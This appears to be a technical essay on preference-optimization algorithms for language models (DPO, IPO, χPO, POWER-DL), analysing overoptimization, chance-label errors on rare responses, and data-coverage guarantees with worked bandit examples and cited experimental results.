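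IPO's optimum also depends on which responses are in the data, even with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows this in its statement of the IPO objective, where a response's score is its chance of beating one drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. If the data contain only A and B, in equal numbers, their win rates are 0.65 and 0.35. With β = 0.1 and equal probabilities under the reference, IPO then makes A 20 times as probable as B.

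We can now add a weak response W that loses to B 95% of the time and, under the Bradley–Terry model, to A 98.7% of the time. If W makes up 80% of the data and A and B 10% each, the win rates of A and B rise to 0.92 and 0.83. IPO's optimal ratio of A to B drops from 20 to 2.5, although the preference between them hasn't changed. DPO's optimal ratio is a million to one in both cases. IPO's optimum is much more moderate, but it partly reflects how weak the responses compared with A and B are.

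### Does training last long enough for this to matter?

No training run reaches an infinite margin. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can limit overfitting by stopping early, and most do, since preference training often lasts only one or a few epochs. One could therefore argue that the infinite optimum has little practical importance.

The speed at which margins grow gives this objection some force. For one isolated pair under plain gradient descent, the gradient is proportional to σ(−z), where z = βm, so z + e^z − 1 grows in proportion to the number of updates. If it takes 1,000 updates to reach 90% confidence in the recorded choice, it takes about 10,000 to reach 99% and 100,000 to reach 99.9%. Optimizers that rescale small gradients can go considerably faster, which may be why the bandit policies became deterministic within 18,000 steps. But a language model that sees each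 comparison once or twice remains far from the limit. Fisch and colleagues are right that β changes only how fast training approaches the limit, not the limit itself, but the speed matters more in a short run.

Results from the first epoch also weaken the argument about single labels. Until a comparison repeats, each label is a new sample from the population of raters, so on average the updates follow the loss for the true preferences. If raters prefer one response 80% of the time, that loss reaches its minimum at a finite difference in implicit reward. The best Pythia runs with small β peaked about a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before any comparison had repeated. Fitting each pair's single label too closely, the mechanism Azar and colleagues describe, therefore cannot be the main reason for the decline that followed. It is a more plausible explanation for the experiments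 of Barla and colleagues, where win rates fell after several epochs.

Even in the first epoch, the finite targets are large when β is small. A preference of 0.8 requires a margin of 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 139 at β = 0.01. The margin starts at zero, and after a few hundred updates it is likely to be well short of the target on most pairs, so the loss keeps pushing the policy away from the reference until training ends. How far the policy moves then depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of updates, and only slightly on β. This fits the Pythia runs with small β, in which KL was still rising while the win rate fell.

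Early stopping is thus a crude substitute for the KL penalty, because it ends training on all pairs at once even though the model learns from them at different speeds. The model quickly learns a difference that recurs throughout the data, such as length, because thousands of comparisons push it in the same direction. By the time it has learned a subtler difference that matters for only a few prompts, it may have taken the first much too far. A KL penalty with a fixed, accurate reward would instead limit each change according to how much it improves the response.

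Developers must also know when to stop training. Neither the training loss nor the loss on held-out comparisons reliably identifies the best checkpoint, so they have to generate responses at intervals and have people or a trusted model judge them. Under IPO, when they stop should matter less, because the gradient on a pair shrinks as its margin approaches the target. The results for the largest Pythia model are consistent with this, but those for the smaller ones show that IPO training can also run too long.

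## How do rarely sampled good and bad responses mislead the training?

The comparisons don't determine the value of an unseen response. When a response appears in just one comparison, the loss does determine its value, but from a single rater's choice, which may have been a fluke. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, argue that such flukes mislead direct preference objectives in two ways. In Type I reward hacking, a rarely sampled poor response looks better than it is, and training makes it too probable. In Type II reward hacking, a rarely sampled good response looks worse than it is, and training suppresses something the model already did well.

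The errors come from which responses happened to be sampled, and a policy that minimizes the loss reproduces them. This differs from what "reward hacking" usually means, which is that a policy has found and exploited a fault in its reward, because nothing here searches for faults.

The two types arise from two mismatches between distributions. The first is between the learned policy and the data, because training can produce a policy that often gives responses the comparisons barely cover. This mismatch is well known in offline reinforcement learning, where training usually relies on a recorded dataset alone. Preference training also starts from an initial model, the reference policy, which creates a second mismatch between that model and the data. The initial model may already be good at something that hardly appears in the comparisons, for example because the responses in the dataset came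 from other models. A few unlucky labels can then undo part of what it had learned.

### How much one label is worth

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose partly at random. If one response's reward is one unit lower than another's, a rater still prefers the worse response with probability σ(−1), or 27%. Repeated comparisons reduce such errors. With five comparisons, the worse response wins the majority 12% of the time, and with 25 comparisons, 0.7% of the time.

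One label is therefore only weak evidence of which response is better. Suppose a response is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than its opponent. After a single win, the chance that it is better is 73%. After seven wins and three losses, it is 98%. Direct preference objectives don't account for this difference in evidence. For an isolated pair with one label, the DPO loss is lowest at an infinite margin, as the last section explained. IPO's target margin is finite, but it is the same after one comparison as after a hundred unanimous ones.

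### A poor response that wins by chance

Rashidinejad and Tian prove this using bandit problems with three responses, A, B and C. Each of the N comparisons in the dataset is between A and B with probability 1 − 1/N and between A and C with probability 1/N, so C appears once on average, however large the dataset is.

All true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy's logits do too, so no response can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as another. The proof also makes the task easier by assuming that an oracle has revealed the best logits for A and B, which leaves only C's logit to learn.

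In the simplest case, A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and the initial policy is uniform. The best policy in the class has logits of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. It chooses A with probability e/(2 + e) ≈ 0.576, which is also its expected reward.

Now suppose that C appears in exactly one comparison and wins it. The only part of the DPO objective that depends on C's logit θ_C is then

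(1/N) log σ(β(θ_C − 1)),

which training maximizes. This expression rises with θ_C over the whole permitted range, so the optimum is at θ_C = 1. The factor 1/N makes the term small, but nothing else in the objective opposes it, so its size does not affect where the optimum lies. C becomes as probable as A, and the expected reward is e/(1 + 2e) = 0.422, a loss of 0.154 against the best policy.

IPO makes the same mistake at every β. Its target is for C's logit to exceed A's by 1/(2β), but the limit on the logits rules out a gap that large, so training raises C's logit as far as it can. IPO does worse without the oracle, which holds A's logit at 1, so the oracle isn't the cause. Without it, at β = 0.5 and with a large dataset, the logits of A, B and C are about 0.46, 0 and 1, and the expected reward is 0.30, below the initial policy's 0.33.

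C appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which falls from 0.5 at N = 2 toward 1/e ≈ 0.37 as N grows. It then wins with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The chance of this bad luck is therefore always at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 9.9%.

In another instance, responses A and B are both good, and the initial policy is already the best in the class. C again wins its only comparison, and DPO raises its probability until all three responses are equally likely. The table gives the numbers for both instances and for an instance of Type II reward hacking.

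| | Type I, one good response | Type I, two good responses | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards of A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Initial probabilities | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 |
| The one comparison with C | C beats A | C beats A | A beats C |
| Probabilities after DPO | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Expected reward, initial to final | 0.333 to 0.422 | 0.845 to 0.667 | 0.576 to 0.333 |
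| Expected reward of the best policy | 0.576 | 0.845 | 0.576 |

Rashidinejad and Tian derive their Proposition 1 from the two Type I instances. It covers DPO, IPO, SimPO and, for β up to 1/3, χPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by its length and sets a minimum margin, while χPO penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly than DPO does. For any N of at least 2, each method has an instance in which it has at least a 9.9% chance of ending more than 0.15 below the best expected reward. Plentiful data on the good responses does not prevent this, since every comparison in both instances includes one of them.

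With one good response, DPO's final policy is better than its initial one, but it can be worse than the policies it passes through during training. Suppose that all logits start at zero, β is at most 1, N is large, and gradient descent has to learn every logit without an oracle. Each pass over the data makes N − 1 updates from the comparisons of A with B and one from the comparison of C with A. The logits of A and B would therefore reach 1 and 0 while C's had hardly moved, and the expected reward would rise from 0.333 to nearly 0.576. Further passes would then fit the one wrong label, and the expected reward would fall to 0.422 while the loss kept falling. This rise and fall is the pattern seen in overoptimization, and it occurs here even though the loss fully determines the final policy.

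This process is slow, though, because C's logit moves once per pass. Chance labels, like the infinite margins of the last section, therefore better explain a decline after several epochs than one within the first.

### A good response that loses by chance

In the Type II instance, C is the only good response, and the initial policy chooses it 57.6% of the time. No policy in the class does better, so training should ideally leave the policy unchanged. But with the same probability as before, at least 9.9%, C loses its one comparison with A. The DPO objective then contains log σ(β(1 − θ_C)), which is highest at θ_C = 0. Training therefore removes C's entire advantage and makes the policy uniform, which lowers the expected reward by 0.243, to 0.333.

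DPO and SimPO lose more than 0.1 here at any β, and IPO and χPO lose that much for β up to 1 (Proposition 2). IPO's solution is θ_C = max(0, 1 − 1/(2β)), which is as bad as DPO's when β is 0.5 or below. IPO loses 0.124 at β = 1 but only 0.025 at β = 5. Its finite target therefore protects the initial model when β is large, but the same β would also keep IPO from learning much from reliable comparisons.

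Developers often add an SFT term to DPO. The proposition also covers this combination, and the added term does not help. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, and one of them has to win each time even though both are worthless. The SFT term therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate worthless responses. The proof in *Sail into the Headwind* slightly overstates the term's benefit to C, because it counts C as the chosen response in one comparison out of N, although C lost its only comparison. Even with this assumption, the term lowers C's logit for any N above 3.

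In the Type II instance, quality falls from the start, unlike in typical overoptimization. A developer would more likely notice this as a lost skill. For example, a model might chat better after preference training but be worse at arithmetic.

### Why a small divergence prevents neither type

Direct preference objectives are supposed to guard against such errors by keeping the policy near the initial model. In these instances the policies do stay near it. With one good response, the KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.08 nats for the policy that DPO learns and 0.12 for the best policy. A limit of 0.10 would have admitted the mistaken policy and ruled out the best one. With two good responses, the final KL is 0.10, and in the Type II instance it is 0.12. (All these numbers are small partly because the limits on the logits keep every policy in the class fairly close to every other.)

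Offline reinforcement learning often uses pessimism, which means assuming the worst about actions that the data barely cover. An algorithm can lower the estimated value of rare actions, or keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. A KL penalty toward π_ref resembles the second method, but π_ref is the initial model, which may not have collected the data. With one good response, the initial policy chooses C a third of the time, while the dataset contains C only once. Staying close to the initial policy therefore means still choosing C often, when a pessimistic algorithm would avoid it.

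If the comparisons had come from the initial model, C could not have been so rare. Two independent draws from that model include C 29% of the time in the instance with two good responses and 82% of the time in the Type II instance. Proposition 1 therefore does not contradict the theoretical guarantee for χPO (discussed in the next section), which assumes data from the initial model. Rashidinejad and Tian consider that assumption restrictive because many developers use existing datasets that other models produced.

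Staying close to the initial policy should help more against Type II, where that policy was right. It fails for DPO because the loss has no KL term that could outweigh the comparison, so the single label moves the optimum to the edge of the permitted range at any β. An explicit KL penalty with enough weight would keep C near its initial probability. With one good response, however, the same penalty would keep the policy near uniform, with an expected reward of 0.333, which is worse than the result of the mistaken training. Rashidinejad and Tian call this underoptimization, meaning that the policy misses a well-covered improvement because that improvement is far from the initial policy. Changing β may not fix both problems, since a smaller β may reduce underoptimization on one prompt and worsen overoptimization on another.

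### What the proofs assume

Earlier researchers had also proved that DPO can fail, but Rashidinejad and Tian claim a stronger result. Azar and colleagues needed rewards without an upper limit, whereas Rashidinejad and Tian keep all rewards between 0 and 1. They object that a proof by Huang and colleagues, who designed χPO, changes the parameter of a response that has no samples, which gradient-based training would not do. They also object that a proof by Song and colleagues relies on events whose probability approaches zero. In Rashidinejad and Tian's instances, C has a sample, and the probability of failure never drops below 9.9%.

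Training can fail with a finite reward and a single real comparison, so neither unanimous raters nor an empty region of the data is essential. The constant probability is less convincing, because it depends on making C rarer as the dataset grows. If C instead had a fixed share of 1% of the comparisons, the chance that it appears exactly once would be 37% with 100 comparisons but only 0.04% with 1,000. With 1,000, C would appear about ten times, and its wins and losses would usually rank it correctly. Whether C's share stays constant or shrinks in language data is an empirical question, but a shrinking share is plausible because larger datasets bring in new prompts and new kinds of response, many of them only once.

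The damage also depends on how the example is constructed. If many prompts each had an independent version of the problem, this particular accident would lower reward by an average of about 0.015 per prompt in the Type I instance with one good response, and about 0.024 in the Type II instance. These losses are small because the logits are limited. Without limits, C's logit under DPO would rise or fall indefinitely, and C would end up with all the probability or none. A real language model has no such limits, though a short training run has a similar effect.

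It is also unclear what corresponds to C in a language model. If C is an exact string, almost every response in a preference dataset counts as rare, because it occurs only once. But the model does not learn about each string separately. If a thousand similar summaries are each compared with a response that is one unit better, they lose about 731 comparisons and win 269, so their shared weights get about 731 updates in the right direction and 269 in the wrong one. Parameter sharing let a single update affect unrelated responses in the experiments on likelihood displacement, but here it helps by averaging out the errors. The taxonomy therefore applies best to rare kinds of response, such as a style of proof that appears in three comparisons out of 60,000, because chance errors in those three labels may determine whether the style becomes more or less likely.

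### Two remedies as tests of the diagnosis

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a remedy for each type, and the bandit problems can be used to check whether the remedies act on the supposed causes.

The one for Type I is a new objective called POWER. It trains the policy against an adversary that may choose any reward function which still fits the comparisons reasonably well, and which picks the one that makes the policy look worst next to a baseline. A response whose high value rests on a single comparison is vulnerable to this, since the adversary can lower its value at little cost to the fit. In place of the KL penalty, POWER uses a weighted entropy, which encourages the policy to spread its probability and gives each response a weight that depends on its length. The whole construction reduces to a single loss. When every response has length one, as in the bandit problems, the loss on one comparison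 is

−log σ(β[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]) − ηβ log π(y_w),

where η sets the strength of the second term.

Proposition 4 shows that POWER finds the best policy in the Type I instances if η is large enough. With one good response, η must exceed (2 + e)/(N − 2 − e), where N, the number of comparisons, must be at least five. At N = 1,000 the threshold is below 0.005. A small η is enough because the wrong label has a weight of only 1/N, while the second term averages over all the chosen responses, which almost never include C.

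This supports the diagnosis of Type I, because pushing against rarely chosen responses removes the error. It is weaker evidence for POWER in particular. For responses of length one, POWER's second term is an ordinary SFT term. With a uniform reference policy, the reference probabilities cancel out of the DPO margin, so DPO with an SFT term has the same objective as POWER in this instance and solves it equally well. The weighted entropy only removes the reference policy here.

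Proposition 4 shows that POWER fails in the Type II instance. Like DPO, it learns the uniform policy and loses more than 0.2. Only the initial model indicated that C was good, but the POWER objective does not include that model, and its SFT term pushes the policy toward A and B. Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that, given enough data, POWER performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. That guarantee does not help here, because every policy that the data cover well mostly chooses between two worthless responses.

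Both instances therefore call for caution about one comparison, but a cautious policy should treat C differently in each. In the instance with one good response, it should lower C's probability, because C is rare. In the Type II instance, it should leave C's probability unchanged, because the initial model favoured C. A developer cannot tell from the comparisons alone which situation applies.

The remedy for Type II is to let the labels change during training. Ordinary training fixes the label for the recorded choice at 1. If the label is instead a number l between 0 and 1, the gradient pushes the implicit reward difference z = βm in proportion to l − σ(z), the gap between the label and the policy's prediction. On unreliable comparisons, dynamic labels move toward values that shrink this gap and therefore the gradient, so the policy stays near its initial behaviour on those comparisons.

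A simplified version shows how moving the label toward the policy's prediction can let the policy learn from frequent pairs but barely from rare ones. Suppose z changes at the rate A(l − σ(z)), where l is the label, σ(z) is the policy's prediction, and A is larger for pairs that come up more often. The label changes at the rate B(σ(z) − l). If the label starts at 1 and the prediction at 50%, the two meet at 93% for a frequent pair with A = 40B, so the policy learns the preference. For a pair a thousand times rarer, with A = 0.04B, they meet at 50.5%, so the policy barely changes. In the Type II instance, this would leave C with nearly all of its initial advantage.

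The drawback is that training ignores rare labels whether they are right or wrong. At a reward gap of one unit, 73 of every 100 ignored labels are correct. The method is therefore most useful when the initial model is already good. POWER-DL combines both remedies and lets developers trade protection against one type for protection against the other.

This is harder to apply to language. In a bandit problem, the empirical preference for a pair is the share of its comparisons that each response won, and more comparisons make that share more reliable. But most preference datasets have only one label for each pair, so the number of comparisons can't distinguish reliable pairs from unreliable ones. If dynamic labels still distinguish them, it must be because the model quickly learns preferences that many pairs share, before those pairs' labels have moved far, and learns the exceptions slowly.

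### What the benchmarks can show

Rashidinejad and Tian tested POWER-DL on language models in two kinds of setting. In one, they trained on an existing preference dataset. In the other, they sampled responses from the initial model, which narrows the mismatch between that model and the data. They compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, both judged by language models. POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. They report that it also consistently outperformed the other methods they tried.

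These differences are large, but they are the best cases, and the method's inventors ran the comparison. They are also hard to attribute to one cause. POWER weights each log-probability by the inverse of the response's length, which DPO does not do. Length was among the features the small Pythia models relied on most, and judges may have preferences about it too, so the weighting alone could account for some of the gain. POWER-DL also adds an SFT term, removes the reference policy from the loss and changes the labels. Comparing POWER-DL with SimPO is more informative than comparing it with DPO, because SimPO also normalizes for length and has no reference policy. Even then, a gain could come from the SFT term or the labels, and either might help for reasons unrelated to chance errors on rare responses.

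The tests of other skills bear more directly on Type II. Chat-oriented preference data may contain few comparisons that depend on mathematics, but the initial model has already learned much of it, just as the initial policy in the bandit problem already favoured C. If chance labels damage skills that the data rarely covers, accuracy on mathematics should fall under DPO but not under POWER-DL. Rashidinejad and Tian report that POWER-DL maintained or improved performance on mathematical reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following.

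This is consistent with the diagnosis, but a fall in mathematical accuracy under another method would not prove that chance labels caused it. Likelihood displacement or a shift toward shorter or more conversational answers could also lower accuracy, even if every label were correct.

A benchmark score averages over many prompts and does not show which responses gained or lost probability, or how often similar responses appeared in the training data. To tell the two types of error apart, a researcher would have to plant them in the data. They could add a recognizable kind of poor response to a few comparisons, label it as chosen in some copies of the dataset and as rejected in others, and measure how often each trained model produces it. They could do the same with a rare skill that the initial model already has. If chance labels matter as much as the taxonomy suggests, flipping a few labels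 should noticeably change these rates, and the effect should fade as more correctly labelled comparisons of the same kind are added.

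## How much of the response space must the data cover?

In the bandit problems of Rashidinejad and Tian, a response that appeared in only one comparison was enough to mislead training. More data on that response would have helped, but no dataset can sample every possible answer well. Theorists of offline learning therefore ask how much coverage a method needs to provably work. Two teams have diagnosed DPO differently. Song and colleagues argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs more coverage than RLHF because it does not enforce the KL penalty outside the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak even when training enforces it.

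### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Coverage conditions limit the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which compares how often a policy gives a response y with how often the reference policy does. Both teams assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the data, so a ratio of 100 means that the policy gives a response 100 times as often as it appears in the data.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001.

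| Condition | Requirement | Smallest C₀ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C₀ for every response y and every policy π in the class | 1,000 |
| Local coverage | The same, but only for policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε | 37 for ε = 0.1, 221 for ε = 1 |
| Single-policy coverage | π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C₀ for every y and one policy π* | 2, if π* always answers A |

Global coverage requires the data to cover even a policy that always answers C. Local coverage requires this only for policies near the reference, and a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can answer C at most 3.7% of the time. Under single-policy coverage, the data need not include C if the policy we want to compete with never uses it.

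*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines its all-policy and single-policy conditions with this maximum ratio. Huang and colleagues instead average the ratio over the policy's own responses. This average is the sum of π²/π_data from the first section, with π_ref in place of π_data, and it is never larger than the maximum.

There are about 10^235 possible strings of fifty tokens. If the policy class includes a policy that always outputs the string least likely under the reference policy, C₀ is at least about 10^235.

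### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues judge a policy by its score J on the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward. They assume that training produces a reward whose mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is at most δ. This reward is the reward model in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO, so both methods start with the same bound on reward error.

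The learned policy falls short of the best one only because of reward errors on the responses that these two policies give. If a policy gives some response ten times as often as the reference does, an error on that response can count ten times as much. Up to a constant, the shortfall in J is therefore at most C₀√δ, where C₀ bounds the ratio of a response's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability under the reference.

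For RLHF, one can say in advance where that policy will be. The reference policy is always available and has a KL of zero, so training will choose another policy only if its gain in learned reward pays for its KL. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, and so

KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

Local coverage within this distance is then enough. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) can be arbitrarily large on a response that the data omit. The proof for DPO therefore requires global coverage, and Song and colleagues show that DPO has no performance guarantee without it.

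### A policy with infinite KL

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy gives only the first two. With numbers filled in, let π_ref be (0.5, 0.5, 0), let β be 0.1, and let the best policy be (0.8, 0.2, 0). Now lower the implicit rewards of the first two responses by 0.01 each. This multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and leaves 0.095 for the third response:

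(0.724, 0.181, 0.095).

The learned reward is off by only 0.01 on every response the data can contain, so δ is 0.0001. The margin between the first two responses is also unchanged, so the DPO loss equals that of the best policy. But the third response has zero probability under the reference and positive probability under the policy, which makes the reverse KL infinite and J minus infinity. This is the same leak that Rafailov and colleagues described, but here it occurs even though the implicit reward's absolute values, and not only its differences, are nearly right on every response in the data. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

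The harm is smaller than the infinity implies, because true rewards are bounded. Moving 9.5% of the probability can lower the expected reward by at most 9.5% of the range between the best and worst rewards, and the third response might be good. As in the earlier examples, the loss permits such a policy, but gradient descent may not reach it.

A real language model also never gives a string a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave the third response a probability of 10^−10, the KL would be about 2 nats, and for a string with probability 10^−235, it would be about 51 nats. The learned reward would still be accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, because the third response would have almost no weight in that average.

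The separation also depends on assuming bounded rewards for RLHF alone. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model gave the third response an unbounded score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas there is no natural way to bound β log(π/π_ref) for every response. This is a fair description of practice, but it means that RLHF's advantage comes partly from bounded rewards, as well as from using fresh samples to measure the KL.

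The bound on RLHF's KL is also loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats. Song and colleagues note that a policy at a fixed KL distance can have a density ratio as large as exp(KL/π(y)). At 20 nats, that is e^200 for a response the policy gives 10% of the time. So local coverage is always finite, but requiring it to be small is a strong assumption.

### Why KL is a poor measure of missing evidence

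Huang and colleagues start with this last difficulty. The table shows a policy that gives one response 30% of the time and splits the remaining 70% among the other responses in the same proportions as the reference. As that one response becomes rarer under the reference, the evidence about it shrinks much faster than the KL grows.

| Reference probability of the response | Expected appearances in 5,000 comparisons | KL from the reference | Average ratio, E_π[π/π_ref] |
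|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.78 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.46 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2.15 | 900 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 3.53 | 90,000 |

Between the first row and the third, the number of appearances falls by a factor of 100. The average ratio rises by a factor of 95 while the KL less than triples, so the ratio tracks the loss of evidence more closely than the KL does. The average ratio equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, a measure of distance between distributions that averages (π/π_ref − 1)²/2 over the reference policy's responses.

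The average ratio also limits how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If e(y) is the error on response y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| ≤ √( E_π[π/π_ref] · E_ref[e²] ).

If the learned reward in the table's first row is right except that it overrates the 1% response by one unit, its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is 0.1. The policy gives that response 30% of the time, so the average error over its own responses is 0.3, just under the formula's limit of 0.31. A penalty on χ² divergence therefore grows with how unreliable the policy's rewards could be. It provides the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning without a separate uncertainty estimate for each response.

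### One more term in the loss

With a χ² term added to the KL penalty, the RLHF objective becomes E_π[r] − β KL − β χ². Its solution satisfies

r(y) = β [ z + log z ] + constant, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y).

DPO's derivation gave the same equation with only log z in the bracket. Huang and colleagues replace each log-ratio log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, which gives χPO. They also clip the difference between the two responses' terms at twice the reward range. They keep the KL term, with any positive weight, because a χ² penalty alone can set probabilities to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy.

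The new χ² term penalizes large ratios heavily. If true rewards span a range of R_max, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R_max/β), but with the χ² term the limit is about 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 22,026 and 11. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 0.1%, and the learned reward puts it one unit above all the others. Its probability rises to 96% under the KL penalty, but only to 0.9% with the χ² term. The smaller increase limits the damage if the high reward is a mistake, but if the reward is genuine, χPO forgoes most of the improvement unless β is much smaller. At β = 0.01, the response's probability reaches 9.6%.

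### The guarantee for χPO

Let n be the number of comparisons and C* the average ratio for a policy π* with which we want to compete. With high probability, Huang and colleagues prove, the expected reward of the χPO policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

√(cC*/n) + βC* + c/(βn),

where c depends on the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class. The first term is the error in estimating the rewards, the second is the cost of too strong a penalty, and the third is overoptimization, which grows as β shrinks. With the best β, all three are of the order √(cC*/n). The bound holds for every π* at once, and C* is 1 for the reference policy, so with enough data χPO cannot end up much worse than where it began. DPO's bound depends instead on the worst-covered policy in the class.

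The best β depends on C*, which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without knowing C* still gives a guarantee, but one that depends on C* instead of its square root. The constant c also grows exponentially with the reward range, because under the Bradley–Terry model, nearly unanimous preferences give little information about the size of the reward difference.

Huang and colleagues use a prompt with four responses to show that no similar guarantee holds for DPO. The reference policy samples a_0 half the time, a_1 and a_2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and a_3 otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for a_0, 1 for a_1 and 0 for the other two. The learner considers only the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of a_1 and a_2. There is a 6% to 14% chance, depending on n, that neither a_1 nor a_2 appears in the data, in which case both reward functions fit equally well. The proof breaks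 the tie adversarially, so the learner picks the wrong one.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO then gives the worthless a_2 about 96% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. χPO has the same error in its reward estimate but gives a_2 only 0.5% of the time and a_0 over 99%, for an expected reward of 0.50. DPO also reduces the probability of a_0, the best response in the data, from 50% to 4%, which is another way likelihood displacement can occur. Adding an SFT term doesn't help, because the reference policy gives a_1 and a_2 equally often, so the term favors neither over the other.

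With a larger β, DPO does almost as well as χPO here, reaching an expected reward of 0.47 at β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which a_0 is only slightly better than the rest, so that a large β would keep DPO from learning the difference. No single β then suits both prompts, and DPO's shortfall shrinks only like 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but reduces 1/√n by a factor of 32. The theoretical advantage of χPO is therefore mostly that one value of β can work for prompts that would need different values under DPO.

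Their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries fits this interpretation. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

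At their best settings, χPO and DPO are within the margin of error of each other. χPO mainly protects against a β that is too small or training that is too long, and it still lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at equal β also favors χPO somewhat. When the policy is close to the reference, z + log z changes twice as fast as log z, so χPO starts out like DPO with β doubled. Doubling β is unlikely to explain the gap at β = 0.005, but a fairer test would tune β separately for each method and number of epochs.

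### An unenforced penalty or a weak one?

The two counterexamples show different faults. In Song and colleagues' example, the policy's reverse KL is infinite, so the policy would be excluded if training actually enforced the KL penalty. In Huang and colleagues' example, enforcing the penalty would change nothing, because DPO already returns exactly the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus the KL penalty.

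An enforced KL penalty and a χ² term also protect against different kinds of responses. With rewards that span one unit and β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets a response's odds grow by a factor of up to 22,026. A nonsense string with a probability of 10^−235 would still be negligible after that increase, but a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 draws can reach 69%. The penalty therefore keeps out individual strings that the reference model would practically never write. It does much less against rare but plausible answers, or against a whole family of poor answers that the learned reward overrates together.

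Neither fault alone can explain overoptimization. RLHF measures KL on its own samples and still overoptimizes, so failing to enforce the KL constraint can't be the only cause. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF, because a modest KL still permits enormous probability ratios between the trained policy and the reference policy. The constraint's weakness can't be the only cause either, since a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples improved on plain DPO in their experiments.

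χPO also inherits more of the enforcement problem than its guarantee suggests. Its loss, like DPO's, leaves unseen responses undetermined. The theorem excludes the bad policies by assuming that the implicit reward has a limited range over all responses, including unseen ones, which in effect caps every ratio in the policy class. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers can control this range by clipping, but the clipping in the loss applies only to compared pairs. Song and colleagues describe a similar ideal fix for DPO, in which one would discard every policy with too large a KL before training begins. Both guarantees thus depend on a restriction on unseen responses that the offline loss does not impose.

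### What real preference data violate

Rashidinejad and Tian objected that the data often do not come from the reference policy, and they used this mismatch to construct instances in which χPO fails. In such cases, coverage should compare the trained policy with the distribution that produced the data, but the χ² term still compares it with π_ref. Suppose the reference policy gives a response 30% of the time, but the dataset contains it only once in a thousand draws. A trained policy that also gives it 30% of the time incurs no χ² penalty for it, although that response alone contributes 0.3²/0.001 = 90 to the true coverage coefficient. Developers can avoid the mismatch by sampling the responses to be compared from the model they are about to train, but then they have to pay for new labels.

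Even with matching data, the coefficients are enormous for whole responses, because the average ratio is always at least e^KL. When Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR data, the policies ended 45 to 69 nats from the reference under DPO and 27 to 49 nats with the added KL penalty. A distance of 27 nats already implies a coefficient above 500 billion, while the dataset has about 92,000 comparisons. The bounds give no useful guarantee for policies that far from the reference, yet DPO often improves models.

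Shared features probably explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues also define coverage by features, so that a response counts as covered if its features are combinations of those in the data. In their example, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contain only the first two, equally often. The third response then has a coverage coefficient of 10 by this definition, but an infinite one if coverage is defined by the ratio of probabilities. In a simulation with 16 features, they trained on comparisons among 50 of 100 responses, and DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it was not among the 50. When they gave 500 responses no shared features and compared only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the uncompared half, regardless of quality. A theory of coverage for language would therefore have to specify which features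 a network uses, and no one can yet identify these in a model with billions of weights.

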